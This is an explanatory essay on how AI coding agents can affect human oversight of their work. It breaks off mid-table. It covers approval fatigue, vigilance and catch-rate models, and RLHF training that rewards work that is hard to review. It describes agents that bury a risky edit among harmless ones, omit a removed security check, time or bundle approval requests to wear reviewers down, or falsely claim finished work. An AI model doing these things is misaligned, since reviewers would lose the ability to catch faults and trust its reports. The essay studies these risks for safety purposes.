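# How AI systems can shape the conditions under which humans oversee them

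## What an AI system can change about its own oversight

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software, runs commands, reads and edits files, and installs whatever the program needs. A developer gives it a task, such as reorganising the part of a program that handles logins. Partway through, the agent stops to ask for permission to run a command, and the developer approves. More requests like this follow. At one point the agent asks which of two designs the developer prefers. When it finishes, it writes a summary of its changes, which the developer reads before deciding whether to keep the work.

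An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission to take one action. Wang, Li and Tian found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and they note that a single coding task can trigger dozens. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, now by default uses an automated check instead of most approval prompts for individual and team subscribers, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its users still read plans, answer questions and rely on summaries.

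Besides doing the task, the agent influences how many requests the developer must answer, what the developer reads about the work, and when questions arrive. These affect whether the developer notices a mistake, and can do so even when everything the agent reports is true.

### Oversight and the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override the behaviour of an automated system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements. Oversight must be deliberate, so somebody must hold the job, and it must be effective, which depends on how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

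Writers differ in how they use "control" and "oversight". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, and uses "oversight" mainly for governance and review after the fact. By these definitions, an approval prompt is mostly control. Writers on AI agents tend to call both "oversight", which suits developers who approve an agent's commands and inspect its finished code in the same afternoon.

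A reviewer is a person who checks, approves or rejects what an AI system has done or proposes to do. In a hospital this might be a senior radiologist who audits colleagues' AI-assisted reports. In agent products it is usually the user. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill at once. The roles then conflict, because the developer wants the login code finished and every careful refusal delays it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that the person who benefits from an approval not be the one who grants it. Few individual users of a coding agent have someone else who could review for them.

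Reviewers also need more than formal authority to oversee an AI system. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. It lists expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation as requirements for that capacity. A coding agent has little immediate influence over a developer's authority or job security, but considerable influence over how long a review takes and what evidence the developer sees.

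### Four oversight conditions

Oversight conditions are the circumstances in which a reviewer works. Four of them lie partly within an agent's reach: timing, attention, workload and isolation.

An AI system can affect when a request reaches its reviewer, both in the reviewer's day and in the course of the work. A prompt may come up just as the developer joins a video call. If the agent asks about a database design before building anything on it, the developer can easily say no, but saying no two hours later may mean redoing much of the work. Agents raise many such questions on their own initiative. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Claude Code was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of stops, and seeking approval or confirmation before an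 action in 11%.

An AI system can affect which parts of its work get a reviewer's attention. If an agent's closing summary names three files, the developer will probably open those three. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from a single company. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it went on to do. One described glancing over the reasoning and list of changes that the agent had written, and concluding from these that it had done the right thing.

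Workload is how much a reviewer must read and decide, and how fast it arrives. An ordinary example of added workload is a 900-line change where 60 lines would do. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the condition in which agents outpace the people who oversee them, which can persist unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts.

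Isolation concerns whom or what the reviewer can consult besides the agent. A developer who meets an unfamiliar software library can ask a colleague about it or ask the agent that chose it. Only 21% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues relied on another developer when they reviewed agent-written code. One person interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues usually had to trust the model when a library was new to them. Another gave two agents the same prompt and was reassured when they agreed, but such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

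These are self-reports from a convenience sample and a small group of heavy users. They show that reviewers rely on material the agent produces and on the agent's choice of when they review. Neither study measured how many faults get through as a result.

### Changing the conditions and lying about the work

An AI agent can change the conditions of review without saying anything false. For example, it can run its tests and report the results correctly, but deliver one risky edit among forty harmless ones, which makes the risky edit harder to find. An agent that reports passing tests it never ran goes beyond changing those conditions, because it makes a false statement about its work.

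In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. An agent can be wrong about its own work, so this figure doesn't show whether the false reports were intentional.

Suppose every sentence in an AI system's summary of its code changes is true, but the summary leaves out the removal of a security check. A reader will naturally infer that nothing else important happened. The omission both misleads the developer about the work and steers attention away from the problem. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a similar effect on professionals who decide with AI support, in which the system can redistribute attention, confidence and responsibility even though a human still makes the final decision.

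A rough test for clear cases is whether the reviewer would find the fault if every false sentence were corrected and everything else stayed the same. If so, the false statements caused the reviewer to miss it; otherwise, the review conditions did. The test doesn't settle the case of the missing security check, because there is no false sentence to correct and adding a single sentence would fix both problems.

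The conditions of oversight matter most when code has a silent defect, a fault that the visible tests do not reveal. The tests pass without tampering, so finding the defect depends on somebody reading the right lines. But some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

### A simple model of the catch rate

The catch rate is the share of faulty or dangerous items that reviewers stop. To stop one, a reviewer has to look at the relevant evidence, recognise the fault in it, and act on what he or she has recognised. In symbols:

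catch rate = P(look) × P(recognise, given a look) × P(act, given recognition)

The probabilities can be multiplied even when the steps influence one another, because each later probability is conditional on the step before. The framework of Gaube and colleagues has a similar order. Information must be available to reviewers, who must detect it and interpret it correctly. They must then be capable of intervening, and the intervention must be feasible.

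In an invented example, the reviewer looks at the relevant lines in 50 out of 100 faulty changes, recognises the fault in 40% of those 50, and rejects the change in 90% of the cases where the fault is recognised. The catch rate is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, so 18 faults are stopped and 82 get through. The table shows variations on this example, also with invented figures.

| Situation | Look | Recognise | Act | Catch rate |
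|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Summary draws the eye elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| The same, and the reviewer is in a hurry | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Summary points to the risky lines | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.288 |

Halving the first term halves the catch rate, even though the reviewer is just as skilled and as willing to object. When two modest changes act on different terms, their effects multiply, and in the third row they cut the catch rate to a quarter of its starting value. Making the reviewer bolder would help little. At the starting point, raising the last term from 0.9 to 1 brings the catch rate only to 0.20.

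An average catch rate can also hide large differences between files. Suppose half of the faults are in files that the summary names, where the reviewer looks 90% of the time, and half are in other files, where the reviewer looks 10% of the time. The average chance of a look is still 50% and the overall catch rate is still 18%, but the reviewer catches 32% of the faults in the named files and under 4% of the rest. If later faults are mostly outside the named files, the overall catch rate falls toward 4% even though the reviewer's habits haven't changed.

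Medical researchers have divided misses in a similar way. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a study in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician never looked directly at the nodule. In 25%, the clinician looked at it only briefly. In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at it for a long time or repeatedly but still did not report it. These categories match the model only loosely, because the last one includes both clinicians who misjudged what they saw and clinicians who suspected a nodule but dismissed the suspicion. The percentages are also shares of the misses, so they cannot go directly into the formula. But in oversight too, the remedy for a miss depends on the stage at which it arose.

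One way to estimate how often reviewers catch AI agents' errors is to plant known, harmless errors and see whether reviewers notice them. Mitchell and colleagues propose this under the name "canaries". A missed planted error shows that some step in the oversight process failed, but finding out which one would also require a record of what the reviewer opened and read.

An AI assistant can improve the conditions of its oversight as well as worsen them. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues asks the agent to diagram how data moves through a large change, and finds this a great help in seeing whether the main parts connect correctly. Well-timed questions also help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. In the survey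 by Wu and colleagues, 57% of users wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code. An agent can hardly avoid influencing its reviewer, since every summary has to put something first and leave something out.

### Side effect, trained tendency, strategy

Suppose the agent finishes the login task late in the day and asks the developer to approve changes to forty files in a single request, with a short, confident summary at the top. One file contains a serious fault, and the developer approves them all. There are at least three possible explanations for why the review was so weak.

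Weak oversight may be a side effect of the working conditions, as when a task touches forty files, the developer is asked for approval only once at the end, and the developer is tired. Psychologists use the term automation complacency for reduced checking of an automated system that usually works. They use automation bias for accepting a machine's advice over other available evidence, as when a developer believes the AI's summary and disregards an error message in the log. Both can occur even if the machine has no representation of the person overseeing it.

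A model's tendency to write brief, confident summaries may instead come from training. Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. If raters preferred brief, confident summaries, training will have made them more common, whether or not they help anyone find faults. This can happen without the model intending to influence the reviewer.

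The remaining explanation is that the model predicts what the developer will inspect and deliberately chooses the bundle, the wording or the timing accordingly. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that agents able to make such predictions could pick plans, explanations or timing that keep a problem undetected.

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that shifts decisions without removing options or changing incentives, such as highlighting the "approve" button in advance. A dark pattern is a design or conversational tactic that steers people against their own interests or intentions, such as putting the "reject" option two menus deep. Either one may come from a product team, and a model could also produce a conversational dark pattern through training or by choice. Anthropic similarly notes that, in its own data, product features such as a planning mode may affect when Claude Code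 stops to ask.

The cause of a single dangerous action may not matter much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take one: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows instructions an outsider planted in a file or web page, or it pursues a goal of its own. The defence in each case is to block the action. Weak review is harder to fix without knowing its cause. Shorter sessions and fewer prompts should help a tired developer, but they would not change a model's trained tendency to write confident summaries, and a model that deliberately chose when to seek approval could adjust to the new schedule.

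## The view that reviewers lose vigilance without any act by the AI

A developer who approves forty files late in the day may miss the fault in one of them simply because people are bad at this kind of work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have held some version of this view since the 1940s. They attribute missed faults to how long the watch lasts, how rare faults are, how reliable the machine is and which other tasks compete for attention. Vigilance can decline in the same way whether a person is monitoring a radar set or an AI agent.

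### Long watches

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed in the 1940s to find out how long airborne radar operators' shifts should be. Participants watched a pointer move in a circle over a plain white surface, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report the skip. After the first 30 minutes participants missed many more skips. Their performance did not recover during the session, but a half-hour break restored it completely.

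Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on it, presents results from three laboratories in which about 30 signals appeared per hour. In one, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50% within two hours.

Mackworth also tested ways of preventing the decline. Some participants received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Others were told to expect more signals whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, and this had no effect. According to *The vigilance decrement*, interruptions, breaks and feedback on performance can reduce the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive does not, so the telephone call probably helped because it broke the monotony.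 A line of text asking a developer to review each command carefully is closer to urging attentiveness than to an interruption.

These experiments apply only partly to code review. Mackworth's skips lasted an instant, so a participant whose mind wandered missed them. An approval prompt stays on the screen until the developer answers it, but the developer may answer without reading it. Research on automation complacency is closer to that situation.

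### Machines that usually work

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied the vigilance findings to process plants and flight decks. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not automate, including watching the automation. Bainbridge argued that nobody can watch well for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not keep checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy out readings without paying attention to them.

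When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator also cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall. Bainbridge proposed having the computer decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. A silent defect in code goes unnoticed in much the same way.

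Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured the effect in a simulated cockpit. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions in which they steered to keep a target centred and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants then had to catch themselves. It caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group detected the routine's failures much less often than those in the variable-reliability group.

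*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report, describes an experiment of the same design with 24 adults and 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The automatic routine handled either 14 of them (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%), which left two or seven for the participant. The researchers told participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also asked them to focus on steering and fuel. The constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block. The variable-reliability group did better in all eleven later blocks and was detecting over 80% of the failures after the fourth, while the constant-reliability group remained at a low level. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved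 but never caught up.

Participants whose machine had a constant reliability of 87.5% performed about as badly as those whose machine had a constant reliability of 56.25%, so the experiment did not show that people watch a more reliable machine less. Performance depended on whether the machine's reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if each later encounter is the same. With so few participants in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the reliability level. Both levels were also far below that of a machine that fails once in a thousand times.

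In one condition of the 1993 experiments, people had only the gauges to watch, with no steering or fuel management. They detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability, so complacency in this setting depended on competing work. A developer who answers prompts from one agent while writing an email, or while a second agent runs, also has competing work, the condition under which detection suffered.

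Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought these findings together by treating complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. People who rely on an imperfect aid make errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because it did not alert them. A developer who never looks for a deleted security check because the tests passed makes an error of omission. In their review, both complacency and automation bias occurred in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

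### Why reviewers miss rare faults

An observer who reports fewer targets may have become worse at seeing them, or may now require more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these causes. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that targets and non-targets make, divided by the spread of those impressions. The criterion is the strength of impression above which the observer reports a target.

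Rare targets mainly affect the criterion. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people detected a larger share of them and also raised more false alarms. Sensitivity did not change during the session, but the criterion became slightly stricter, particularly where targets were rare.

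A calculation shows how large the effect of rarity can be. Imagine a reviewer with d′ = 2 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible and minds a missed fault exactly as much as a needless refusal. If a fraction p of items are faulty, and impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the best criterion, measured from the average impression of a sound item, is

criterion = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

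The second term grows as p shrinks, so the reviewer should demand more evidence when faults are rarer. The table gives the results for 1,000 items. The reviewer's eyesight, skill and alertness are the same in every row.

| Faulty items | Faults caught | Faults missed | Sound items refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 274 | 86 | 63 | 76% |
| 100 | 46 | 54 | 16 | 46% |
| 20 | 3 | 17 | 2 | 17% |

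In the last row, the reviewer makes only 19 mistakes in 1,000 decisions but lets 17 of the 20 faults through. This policy would be sensible if refusing a sound item were as bad as missing a fault, but not if a missed fault deleted a company's database. A reviewer who considered a miss 49 times as bad as a needless refusal would catch about 17 of the 20 faults, but would also refuse about 155 sound items. Few developers would tolerate that many interruptions.

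Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline over time comes from each cause. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity. Some early investigators thought sensitivity suffered more when events came quickly. *The vigilance decrement* gives weight to another possibility, which Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963, that observers may stop attending to the display for part of the time. In the model of the catch rate, inattention makes the reviewer less likely to look at a fault, and poorer sensitivity makes the reviewer less likely to recognize it after looking. A stricter criterion makes the reviewer approve something that seemed slightly odd. Rest would help with inattention but would do little to change a criterion that the reviewer has set to match the rarity of faults.

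### The cost of careful checking

Reviewers may also check less because checking is no longer worth their time. Suppose that reading a command properly takes 20 seconds and that one command in a thousand is harmful. A developer who reads all thousand spends about five and a half hours to catch one harmful command. Skipping the reading is reasonable if the harm would take ten minutes to repair, but reading saves far more time than it takes if the repair would last a week. The developer seldom knows in advance which case applies.

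Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system becomes more reliable, employers must pay sharply more to keep people checking it consistently.

A simple contract shows why reviewers may stop checking carefully when faults are rare. An employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a bonus w for every item that turns out to be correct. Suppose a fraction p of the AI's items are faulty, and careful checking always finds the fault but takes effort that the reviewer values at c. A careful reviewer nets w − c per item, while a careless one averages w(1 − p), because items without faults earn the bonus anyway. Careful checking is worthwhile only if w is at least c/p. If c is $2 and one item in ten is faulty, the bonus must be at least $20. If one in a thousand is faulty, it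 must be at least $2,000, and the employer owes it on every item, including the 999 in each thousand that needed no correction.

Paying a bonus only for faults caught would cost less, but the organisation would need a reliable way to tell real faults from imaginary ones. Bastani and Cachon expect some organisations to delay adopting the better AI, others to rely on it and accept occasional failures, and others to choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. They also find that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others, since people can then check where failures are likely. If errors are instead spread evenly, at a rate of one in a thousand, reviewers can't tell where to start checking.

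A user who approves commands on a personal laptop has no such contract, but weighs the same effort against the same small chance of finding a problem. It is therefore hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a reviewer has lost concentration or decided it isn't worthwhile. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports both in interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. Some deliberately skipped checks when stakes were low, while one said that when busy they might not even realise they had stopped evaluating the output. A break might help that person, but those who skipped checks deliberately would need a reason to believe the stakes were higher.

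### Loss of skill

A tired reviewer recovers after a rest, as Mackworth's participants did. Bainbridge described a slower loss that rest does not repair. Operators control a process smoothly because they practise, and their timing gets worse when they stop practising. Knowledge of how a plant behaves also fades without use. An operator who has watched an automated plant for years may therefore be inexperienced again when it fails, which is when controlling it takes unusual skill.

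Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to intervene suddenly has no such preparation. A developer faces much the same difficulty when an agent works alone for an hour and then asks about one line of code.

Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the manual skills of the first, who had once run the plants by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, might require the greatest investment in training operators.

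In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth gives the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example. The autopilot failed and the pilots had to fly manually at high altitude. One put the aircraft into a stall and misread the instruments. Hallsworth says that under pressure the pilots could not recall skills they had not used for years. He also cites an Anthropic employee who worried more about losing the ability to supervise AI safely than the ability to program on their own.

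Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to keep track of its plan, the tools it selects and what it has already done while judging whether its next action is safe. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have taught the user to make that judgment. People who start learning a subject with an agent's help may never gain the expertise to judge its output. If developers then train models on the approvals of inattentive users, the models may come to produce work that users check even less carefully.

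Mitchell and colleagues combine effects that occur over very different periods. The evidence that attention declines within an hour is strong and goes back to Mackworth. For the slower loss of skill among AI users, they rely partly on self-reports and partly on early studies, one of which measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence does not establish how fast professional developers lose the ability to find faults, or whether occasional work without AI would preserve it.

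Too much review can exhaust people as well. Hallsworth distinguishes "vigilance atrophy", caused by having too little to do, from a "verification burden", caused by having too much to evaluate. He cites a survey of 1,488 workers by researchers at Boston Consulting Group, in which people whose jobs involved a high degree of AI oversight had 12% more mental fatigue. The same person can have both problems in one day, and the remedies conflict, because more frequent questions might make a bored reviewer more alert but overwhelm a busy one.

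### Approval prompts under test

Anthropic published an experiment on approval prompts in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

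Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Testers stop about 17 of every 100 dangerous commands shown early and let 83 pass. After 50 prompts, they stop about 5 of every 100 and let 95 pass, which means they catch 70% fewer. But 83 of those 95 would have passed early as well, so a decline during the session can account for only about 12 of them. Whatever made testers approve the other 83 was already present near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work, failed to understand the command, or cared little about code that was not theirs.

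The figures matter for how agents request permission. Suppose two agents do the same login task and each attempt the same dangerous command. The first asks before searching each file, so the dangerous command arrives as the sixty-first prompt. The second searches all the files with one command, so the dangerous command arrives as the fifth. If the number of prompts really causes the decline, the first agent's command gets past the developer about 95 times in 100 and the second agent's about 83 times. The effect on the developer's attention is the same whether the first agent asks so often because of a product setting, a habit from training or a plan to wear the developer down. A company that wants to protect review therefore has reason to limit needless prompts before it knows what causes them.

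Whether the number of prompts causes the decline is less certain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not state whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been those who clicked through quickly from the beginning, and they might have approved the command at any point. Even with random assignment at the start, some of this problem would remain if some testers finished before their assigned prompt appeared.

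The late group, which caught 5%, must also have been fairly small. Anthropic gives no group sizes, but the overall catch rate was 13.6%, so the late group can have included no more than about 28% of the testers, or roughly 300 people, unless testers in the middle of their sessions did better than those at the beginning. If the group numbered only 100, its result would be based on about five refusals. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with earlier vigilance research, but its exact size is much less certain than the overall catch rate.

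The setting could have biased the catch rate in either direction. People have less to lose in an artificial codebase than in their own projects, which would make them less careful, but knowing they are being evaluated may make them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked far more of the same commands. The outside vendor's part in recording the answers reduces this concern, though Anthropic chose what to test and what to report.

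In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic infers from the first figure that many users approve by reflex. That may be so, but most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. We can't infer much about vigilance from the approval rate without knowing how many prompts users should have refused.

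The gap between the two figures is more informative, though it has more than one explanation. Plans come up less often and set the direction of the work, so users may read them more closely. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another design, whereas few people have a preference about a command that lists files. Either way, the same users who approve almost every command often object to plans, so they still exercise judgement where they expect their answer to change something.

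Many users have given up reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. These choices weaken oversight more than approval fatigue does because nobody sees the command. They are also easier to observe, since they are recorded in the settings.

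### Silent defects in finished code

To find a silent defect, a reviewer has to work out what could be wrong, while a dangerous command can be obvious to anyone who reads it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues studied how 36 people reviewed code that could contain silent defects. Each person completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect, and one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they saw their results after the first round.

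Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and in 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Fatigue alone should have made the second round worse. Feedback between the rounds probably helped, as it does in vigilance experiments, and participants had also learned that some tasks contained traps. One participant described checking more thoroughly after failing a task that had seemed to go well. Practice with the study may also have contributed.

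Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the silent defect. They failed to fix 43 silent defects for which they rated their confidence, and in 34 of those cases (79%) the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence hardly changed in the second round, even though participants had just seen how they had done. A reviewer who is confident despite missing a defect has no reason to take a break or ask for help. Time spent was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. But finding a defect creates work, so the extra minutes do not prove that slower review would have found more.

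In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 tasks the additional checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to write a program that kept a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should come to zero, but testing only ordinary or cancelled charges would not.

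The counts allow a rough comparison with the model of the catch rate. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35, and fixed it in 26 of those 30:

35/71 × 30/35 × 26/30 = 26/71, or about 37%

Two more fixes, one from a generic check and one from inspecting the code directly, bring the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. In more than half of the tasks, the participant did not get past the first step, which was to obtain evidence that revealed the problem. Participants who had that evidence usually understood it and acted on it. An assistant that pointed out the untested requirement could therefore have helped many participants.

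A visible failure seemed to make people look harder, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). This would fit the cockpit experiments, where uninterrupted regularity reduced monitoring. But only six participants contributed to the second figure, and different tasks, with success rates from 8% to 75%, appeared at different positions. The difference persisted after adjusting for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Across the whole study, participants caught silent defects at almost the same rate before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

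### Whether reviewers adapt

People have learned to use other imperfect tools, and they may learn to oversee agents too. A developer who has used an agent for months might know which requests are routine and which need a closer look. They could then ignore most prompts and still catch more of the faults that matter.

Data on the use of Claude Code offer some support for this view. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and so have little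 need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This would be a sensible way to use attention, and it explains both trends better than growing carelessness does. But the number of interruptions doesn't show what share of faults users catch. A user who interrupts in 9% of turns may be catching most of the serious faults or very few, depending on how many there were. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with faults. According to The Decoder, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

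Part of the increase may reflect a difference in how users can reject an action. Users who are asked to approve each action can refuse at the prompt, which does not count as an interruption, while those who have switched the prompts off can only interrupt. The groups may also contain different kinds of people, since those who disliked the agent probably stopped using it well before their 750th session.

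Intervening afterwards works best for mistakes that are visible and reversible. A developer can see an agent rewriting the wrong file, stop it and restore the old version. But a command that deletes unsaved work or sends a password to an outside server may finish before the developer notices. The developer also has no reason to intervene when a defect gives no visible sign.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated long tasks to AI were not measurably better at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. Skill in Python did make a difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If the pattern holds in larger groups, familiarity with the agent cannot replace knowledge of the work, which Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

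Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that agents differ from the tools people have already learned to use. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate at leisure, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while it is carrying out a plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. A developer may spend months learning where one model tends to go wrong, then get a new version that makes fewer mistakes, but in different places.

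## The view that training on human approval rewards work that is hard to review

Even an alert reviewer approves some faulty work because it looks right. If an AI company trains a model on that approval, the model may produce more faulty work that looks right. This would make review harder even if reviewers weren't tired and the model hadn't planned it.

### How approval becomes a training signal

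*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The first is true correctness, which is what the developer wants, such as a program that works on every input. Measuring it can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The second is human ratings, which come from individuals in a hurry who overlook subtle errors and often approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. Collecting even these for every output would be too slow, so developers mostly train on the third, a proxy, which is usually a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer.

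Raters approve some wrong answers. A reward model trained on their ratings gives high scores to whatever the approved answers have in common, perhaps a confident tone or a precise statistic. The language model then generates many answers, and each training update makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A confident wrong answer can score as high as a confident right one, and on a hard question it may be much easier to produce.

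Some flaws in a proxy do little harm because people notice the results. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model whose summaries scored well on an automatic measure but were barely readable. When reviewers share a proxy's weakness, they also fail to notice output that exploits it.

### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks, using models of seven billion parameters, very small by today's standards. In the first, Llama 2 answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

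The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one with a task-specific proxy based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other with a general proxy based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They lacked enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The proxy's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

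Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They had three minutes and the full passage for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training run | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
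|---|---|---|---|
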